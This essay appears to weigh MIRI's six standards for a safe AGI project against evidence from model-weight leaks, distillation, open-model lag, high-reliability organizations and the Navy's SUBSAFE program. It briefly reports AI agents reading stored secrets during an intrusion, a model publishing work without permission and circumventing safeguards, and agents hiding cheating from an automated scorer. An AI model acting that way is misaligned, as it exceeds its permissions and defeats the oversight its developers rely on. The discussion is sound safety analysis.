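- In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology. According to later press reports, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff, but the public learned of it only in 2024.
- In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta had started sharing them with approved researchers.
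- In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its older models.
- A former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. Google found out only after he had finished copying them. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Both leaks of weights came from people the developers had given access to, and both developers had already shared the model outside the company. There is no publicly proven case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. That is little comfort, because Seborer's spying stayed hidden from the public for 70 years, and a careful thief would run a stolen model quietly.

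AI systems may also become insiders. The agents that read OpenAI's stored secrets before the Hugging Face intrusion were not trying to steal model weights, but personnel screening would not stop an agent that tried to.

Companies have complained more about distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September 2026, three American security agencies said that six Chinese companies had run large distillation campaigns against models from several US developers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Better server security doesn't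 prevent distillation, because the rival uses the product that the company sells, but Yudkowsky's project would avoid the problem because it wouldn't sell anything.

### How quickly others catch up

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index of abilities. An earlier Epoch AI average was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that one leading open model matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

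The lag is longer on some tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber abilities, which matter more than most for safety. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. All of these figures measure the lag from a closed model's release. If a company uses a model internally for six months first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a four-month lag after release gives outsiders the same abilities ten months after the company got them.

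Even a ten-month lag is shorter than the one to two years that Yudkowsky wants, but the lag does not measure how fast secrets leak, because developers of open models also hire experienced people, read published papers and make their own discoveries. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

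Reasoning models show how these causes combine. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid its detailed reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. By comparison, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek described its training method in detail, so R1 can be explained without theft, though OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reconstruct.

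A footnote in OpenAI's July 2026 report describes a rare case in which the source of an idea is certain. The company's long-running model posted a method without permission, and other contestants in a public competition kept improving it even after OpenAI withdrew the post. The first record that credited the method trained the competition's small language model in 3,030 steps, and the sixth took 2,890. Contestants in a public competition watch for new tricks and can try them cheaply, so secrets about training a huge model would probably spread more slowly.

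A shortage of chips may slow rivals more than secrecy does, much as a shortage of uranium slowed Kurchatov. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a chip shortage protects less against stolen weights than against stolen ideas.

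### What imperfect secrecy buys

An example with invented numbers shows when imperfect secrecy is worth having. A project builds a dangerous system in month 0, and a rival would independently discover how to build one by month 12. If the project publishes everything immediately, the rival has a system running in month 3. If the project keeps its work secret, the rival has some chance each month of stealing it, and then needs three months to get a system running.

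| Secrecy | Average month in which the rival arrives | Chance of at least 8 months | Chance of the full 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; everything published | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% chance of theft each month | 7.3 | 41% | 17% |
| 5% chance of theft each month | 10.4 | 81% | 66% |
| 1% chance of theft each month | 11.6 | 96% | 92% |

Even poor secrecy more than doubles the average time before a rival arrives. Someone who thinks every extra month helps, because developers can test a little more and defenders can fix a few more weaknesses, should want it. Poor secrecy helps much less when a project must finish 12 months of work before the rival arrives, since with a 20 percent monthly risk the project fails about five times in six. Yudkowsky's plan has this kind of deadline, so his security standard follows from the plan, and people who reject the plan can settle for less.

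The result also depends on when the rival would discover the method independently. If it would do so by month 4, secrecy couldn't delay it beyond that, and the project would gain one month over publishing everything. The four-month lag of open models doesn't show that rivals would discover methods independently that quickly, because those models probably benefited from leaks, published research or distillation. But the lag does suggest that a company a few weeks ahead of its competitors can't create a two-year lead through secrecy.

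Secrecy that fails against one country's spies can still keep a system from everyone else. The Soviet Union did not publish what Fuchs gave it. If each holder has a 90 percent chance of leaving a dangerous AI alone, as assumed earlier, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent with two holders and 35 percent with ten. So a developer that can't stop a determined intelligence service should still keep its weights off the internet.

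## Whether any institution could meet the standards

The Manhattan Project had a wartime budget, armed guards and a general devoted to secrecy, and it still fell short of Yudkowsky's standard for security. By MIRI's account, no AGI project had met all six standards by 2022. Critics can argue that standards no human institution has met cannot guide developers and can only make them despair. They can also argue that nobody can refute a forecaster who predicts disaster whatever a laboratory does.

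The objection's success depends on whether an organization could reach the adequate levels, whether anyone could tell that it had, and whether the list helps an organization that falls short.

### Organizations that rarely fail

In 1984, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that run hazardous technologies for long periods with very few serious accidents. Scholars now call these high-reliability organizations. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described three of them: a California utility's power grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

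The carriers were the most surprising case. Utilities and air traffic control depend on long training and stable teams, but a carrier has a young crew, replaces half its officers every year and has to rebuild its working environment about every 18 months. If crews like that can be reliable, an organization doesn't need exceptional staff to be reliable.

*High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features researchers think such organizations share. Independent channels check one another, the people closest to a danger have the authority to act on it, staff train continually, and everyone studies near misses. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can halt a landing. Yudkowsky's list instead gives one technical leader almost unlimited power.

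The carriers' record is also less encouraging than it looks. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. The Navy had far more aircraft in 1954, so the loss rate fell by less than these totals suggest, but the crews of 2015 clearly benefited from the lessons of decades of wrecks. A scholar quoted in *Organizing for Reliability* recalls an early interest in groups for which "the first error was the last trial". Carriers were never in that position, which is close to Yudkowsky's first critical try.

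### Accidents that care cannot prevent

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in 1984 that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee and failures spread before anyone can react. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, a misleading control panel led the operators to think it had closed, and they cut back the cooling water that the reactor needed. Perrow thought such systems need people on the spot who can improvise when surprised, but also strict obedience to a central plan when failures spread quickly, and that these requirements contradict each other. The Berkeley researchers answered that a carrier crew switches between the two, following rank in quiet periods and expertise in an emergency.

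The Hugging Face intrusion partly fits Perrow's description. OpenAI's agents found a way to cooperate that the company's staff had not planned for, but the warnings arrived over weeks, so people had time to react.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons, which had never exploded by accident. According to his publisher, Princeton University Press, he found a history of close calls in formerly classified archives. One happened during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off an alarm that also rang at other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and gave pilots the signal to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

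In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan gives three reasons to expect more such failures. Adding backup devices often creates hidden faults that disable several of them at once. In tightly connected systems, one failure quickly causes others. The people who run the system have careers and budgets to protect, so they learn too little from their mistakes.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Air traffic control shows why, since its safety depends on the nature of the job as well as on the people doing it. Controllers keep aircraft miles apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake.

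### The submarine safety program

On April 10, 1963, the *Thresher*, the U.S. Navy's most advanced submarine, sank off Massachusetts with 129 people aboard. Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. The Navy immediately limited how deep its other submarines could go until it understood the cause. It also set up a safety program called SUBSAFE.

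*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to a House committee nine months after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, describes the Navy's submarine safety program. The program aims only to keep seawater out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Inspectors want records that someone else can check, not assurances. NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships, says that these records trace some materials back to the quarry. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can't waive a technical requirement, because separate engineers decide what is acceptable. The board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted a similar separation at NASA.

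NAVSEA counts 16 American submarines lost outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963, and one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968. The *Scorpion* had not been certified under the program, and NAVSEA says that no certified submarine has been lost. The comparison slightly favors the program, because only three of the 16 sank after the Second World War, one of them in a collision. Even at that lower rate, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines between 1963 and 2026.

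The record is also long enough to be strong evidence. If the Navy has averaged 70 certified submarines over 60 years, it has gone 4,200 submarine-years without losing one. If the risk were above about 0.07 percent per submarine per year, the Navy would have had at least a 95 percent chance of a loss by now. By the same reasoning, an AI company that has gone five years without a catastrophe can rule out only a yearly risk above 45 percent.

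The program therefore shows that a large bureaucracy can meet a very strict standard for decades, even with ordinary staff and new managers every few years. This is the best evidence against the claim that nobody could meet Yudkowsky's standards. But the Navy started the program after a disaster that it could survive as an institution, and it knew what it was guarding against. Engineers can calculate the pressure of water at any depth and test a pipe joint at more than that pressure, and water behaves the same way during an inspection as it does at sea.

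Some of an AI developer's work is like this. Engineers can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether every copy of a model is accounted for, and who can turn off a monitor. Before any test of a powerful model, a developer could require evidence on each point and have engineers outside the project judge it. Such evidence can still be wrong, as it was for OpenAI's sandbox.

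### What AI developers lack

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, used to work at an engineering firm alongside people who built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles. In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* (2026), he explains that his colleagues knew exactly what each part had to do. For example, a sensor had to measure a certain quantity at a certain rate, within a set margin of error. They understood the design deeply enough to predict the result of each test, and a wrong prediction was a sign of a problem nobody had thought of.

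Joshua Achiam of OpenAI suggested hundreds of pages describing the right behavior and acceptable errors in each area of use. Byrnes doesn't think anyone could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company. If people could list in advance what it should do in every situation, they would not need it to work that out. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that companies already write long specifications for their chatbots. Byrnes answers that a system can be very reliable in familiar conditions and still fail in new ones, like a car that engineers have tested only on a warm, dry indoor track.

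Byrnes still regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for developers, though he doesn't know how to apply them to AGI. AGIs that could seize power have to behave well the first time they get the chance, just as a solar probe's sensor has to work the first time it enters the sun's atmosphere. His position is uncomfortable but consistent, since developers may need to meet a standard that nobody yet knows how to meet.

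*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that when AI does high-risk work, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organization. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), by Raymond Arnold, who helps run the LessWrong forum, examines how AI companies might do this. Arnold spent about ten hours on the research and called the result rough notes. He thought some habits would transfer, such as tracking small failures and resisting oversimplified explanations. But aircraft carriers, power plants and hospitals do much the same work every day and soon find out when they have made a mistake, whereas AI researchers don't. He was also wary of letting the most expert person decide, since the best AI designers may have no alignment mindset.

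Hospitals have tried hardest to copy the carriers. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over about eight or nine years. Arnold cites the report but wasn't sure he believed it. The figures depend on staff reporting unusual events, so the rate could also have fallen because they reported less. Even if the improvement was real, eight years is a long time for an AI company. At that pace, a developer that began such a change in late 2026 would finish around the end of 2034.

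In *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* (2023), Arnold considers companies that plan to use each AI to help align the next. At every step, they have to be willing to stop indefinitely if they can't show that the next system is safe. He expects several obstacles:

- The warning signs are subtle, and it is hard to notice something that would force you to abandon your plans.
- Managers have to find other work for idle staff, who may fear for their jobs and press for a restart.
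- Researchers who disagree with the pause can take what they know to a less careful company.

He thinks readiness to stop has to be among a company's top three priorities, and suspects leaders rank it somewhere in the top seven. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that they can pause for weeks, which is more than a pessimist might have expected in 2023. But they haven't faced the indefinite pause he had in mind.

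Biological laboratories, which handle dangerous material while doing new research, may be a closer match than carriers. A commenter on Arnold's post reported that his wife had worked in a high-security laboratory where trained scientists put off changing the filters and batteries in their protective suits and worked through the night without proper sleep. This is one secondhand anecdote, but it resembles what Sagan would predict. Another commenter recommended chip design companies as a model. One serious bug can cost them billions, so they employ a separate testing team, often larger than the design team, to find as many important faults as it can. Chip testers have a specification to test against, so this precedent helps most with the parts of AI work that people can specify.

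Another commenter predicted that nearly every company with a strong culture of responsibility would turn out to answer to a government regulator. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, fits that prediction, since a federal regulator backed it. If the commenter is right, whether a company could meet the standards by itself is the wrong test of whether they are attainable.

### Which standards anyone can check

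A standard is more useful if everyone can recognize when a developer fails it. The six dimensions differ greatly in this respect.

| Standard | How to test it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security | Hire skilled attackers and let them try to steal the weights | Whether a better-funded thief would succeed |
| Closure | Give different teams harmless invented secrets and watch where they turn up | What people will reveal after they leave |
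| Trustworthy command | Order a surprise halt and time how long it takes to stop every copy | Whether leaders would halt when billions of dollars depend on continuing |
| Common good commitment | Look for decisions that cost the company money or power | Whether leaders would give up far more power than they have now |
| Resources | Compare the project's models with its rivals' | What rivals have not released |
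| Alignment mindset | No agreed test | Whether the project has it at all |

Security has the best test because failure is visible. If hired attackers get the file, the developer has not met the standard, whatever its leaders believe. Command can also be partly tested. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI took six extra days to shut down a version of the model that it had missed. A drill could have revealed that weakness earlier.

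The critics are right about alignment mindset, which is the hardest dimension to test and the one that matters most to Yudkowsky. A board that lacks it can't choose a technical leader by interviewing candidates, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2017 that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares. They may have been the best judges available, but outsiders have no way to find out if they are wrong. A company that gets their approval also can't show anyone else why it deserved it.

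Two kinds of experiment could help. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Such contests measure whether people can find a planted fault. Would-be technical leaders could also be tested on foresight by writing sealed forecasts of how the next model will misbehave. Judges would have to count false alarms as well as hits, since anyone can predict every possible failure. A leader who consistently did better than ordinary safety staff would have shown something like alignment mindset, and the evidence would not depend on Yudkowsky's judgment. The main limitation is that the score would cover only failures that people survive.

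### What a partial improvement is worth

Yudkowsky's list also grades projects below the adequate level, so a company that encrypts its code can use it to find a next step, even if the company will never be able to keep out a major intelligence service. But a partial improvement may accomplish nothing, because his plan works only if the project succeeds on every dimension.

He gave his answer in an essay about helping humanity die with dignity, posted on April 1, 2022, two months before MIRI published the list. The argument is serious despite the April Fools' Day date. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people who found this discouraging should aim to improve the odds of survival anyway. He measures dignity in bits. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and a project that doubles the odds earns one bit.

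| Chance of survival | After the odds double | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 points |

Doubling the odds of survival ten times would raise the chance from 0.1 percent to about 51 percent, so a series of small improvements could in principle save the world. Yudkowsky warns readers not to count on this, because he expects more bad surprises than good ones. He also advises against adopting a desperate scheme on the grounds that everyone is doomed otherwise. In his view, people can benefit from a lucky break only if they have kept working on the problem as it really is.

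This answers the charge that he advises giving up. But the table also shows that partial improvements matter most to people who disagree with him. The same doubling of the odds adds about 89 times as much to the chance of survival for someone whose starting estimate is 80 percent as for someone whose starting estimate is 0.1 percent. Karnofsky, who thinks flawed organizations may get by, therefore has a better reason than Yudkowsky to use the lower levels of Yudkowsky's list.

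### Whether the forecast assumes incompetence

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, suggested that MIRI's case was almost more about sociology than computer science. He thought it seemed to assume that people react too late, refuse to give up profits and fail to cooperate, and that it sounded overconfident because nobody can predict such things. Stefan Schubert, a researcher, similarly argued that whether AI causes disaster is uncertain because it depends on how society responds, which is itself uncertain.

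Bensinger replied in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023) that he makes strong claims about AI but only weak ones about society. One weak claim is that if fifty large AI companies could use a dangerous AGI, at least one would. Even if each company had an independent 95 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all fifty would do so is under 8 percent. The other weak claim is that humanity does not reliably increase its efforts in proportion to a problem's importance and difficulty.

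He does not rule out that the public will panic and ban some kinds of AI. He thinks a ban might delay superintelligence by five years, or even twenty, but he would still expect catastrophe if superintelligence arrived in 2055 instead of 2035, because someone would still have to align it. He agreed with Schubert that uncertainty about society is one of the main reasons he has any hope. He thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed unless it massively improves its response, and that it should try to.

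The reply succeeds against Moskovitz, since a person can think well of governments and companies and still expect them to fail at a task this hard. It weakens Schubert's argument but doesn't defeat it. A twenty-year delay would be worth little only if alignment stayed out of reach throughout, and in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky says that he doesn't consider any of this impossible in principle. He thinks people with a textbook from a century in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. How much a delay helps therefore depends on how quickly research is approaching the knowledge in that textbook, and Bensinger's argument doesn't settle that.

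The reply also makes the argument depend mostly on the difficulty of alignment, the one standard without an agreed test. The charge that nobody can refute the forecast is strongest here. Yudkowsky said in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that his outlook was grim mainly for technical reasons, and that everyone would die even if the social situation were vastly better. An observer can't check that claim by watching how well companies behave.

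### What would count against the standards

Christiano was more willing to say what would change his mind. *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (AI Impacts, 2019) lists three kinds of evidence: whether AI systems start to behave well only so they can betray people later, despite modest efforts to prevent it; how well simple oversight works; and how institutions handle similar problems. The agents that tried in 2026 to hide their cheating from an automated scorer are a mild version of what he feared.

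Defenders of the standards could name observations of their own. These would count against particular demands on the list:

- **Short safety work:** Developers repeatedly make new models safe within weeks, and outsiders confirm it with tests that the models can't recognize. A two-year lead would then be unnecessary.
- **Harmless thefts:** Thieves run the stolen weights of a leading model for a year, and defenders cope. Strong security would then matter much less.
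- **Ordinary foresight:** In sealed forecasts, ordinary safety staff predict failures as well as the people Yudkowsky trusts. Developers would then not need a rare kind of leader.
- **Lasting safeguards:** The same methods keep working, without repairs, on several generations of much stronger models. So far the evidence points the other way, since OpenAI's long-running model got around safeguards that had been enough for earlier ones.
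- **Restraint by ordinary leaders:** Several competing companies hold back a profitable model for a year because of a danger that customers can't see. Trustworthy command would then require less than Yudkowsky asks.

Yudkowsky could discount most of these, because they concern systems below the level at which a misaligned AI could kill everybody. He would have a point about the lasting safeguards, which might all fail at that level. But if no result from a weaker system could ever lower his estimate, his forecast can't be tested until it is too late for the result to help. The harmless thefts are harder for him to dismiss, because his case for strict security relies on what careless people would do with a stolen system, and defenders can study that with existing systems.
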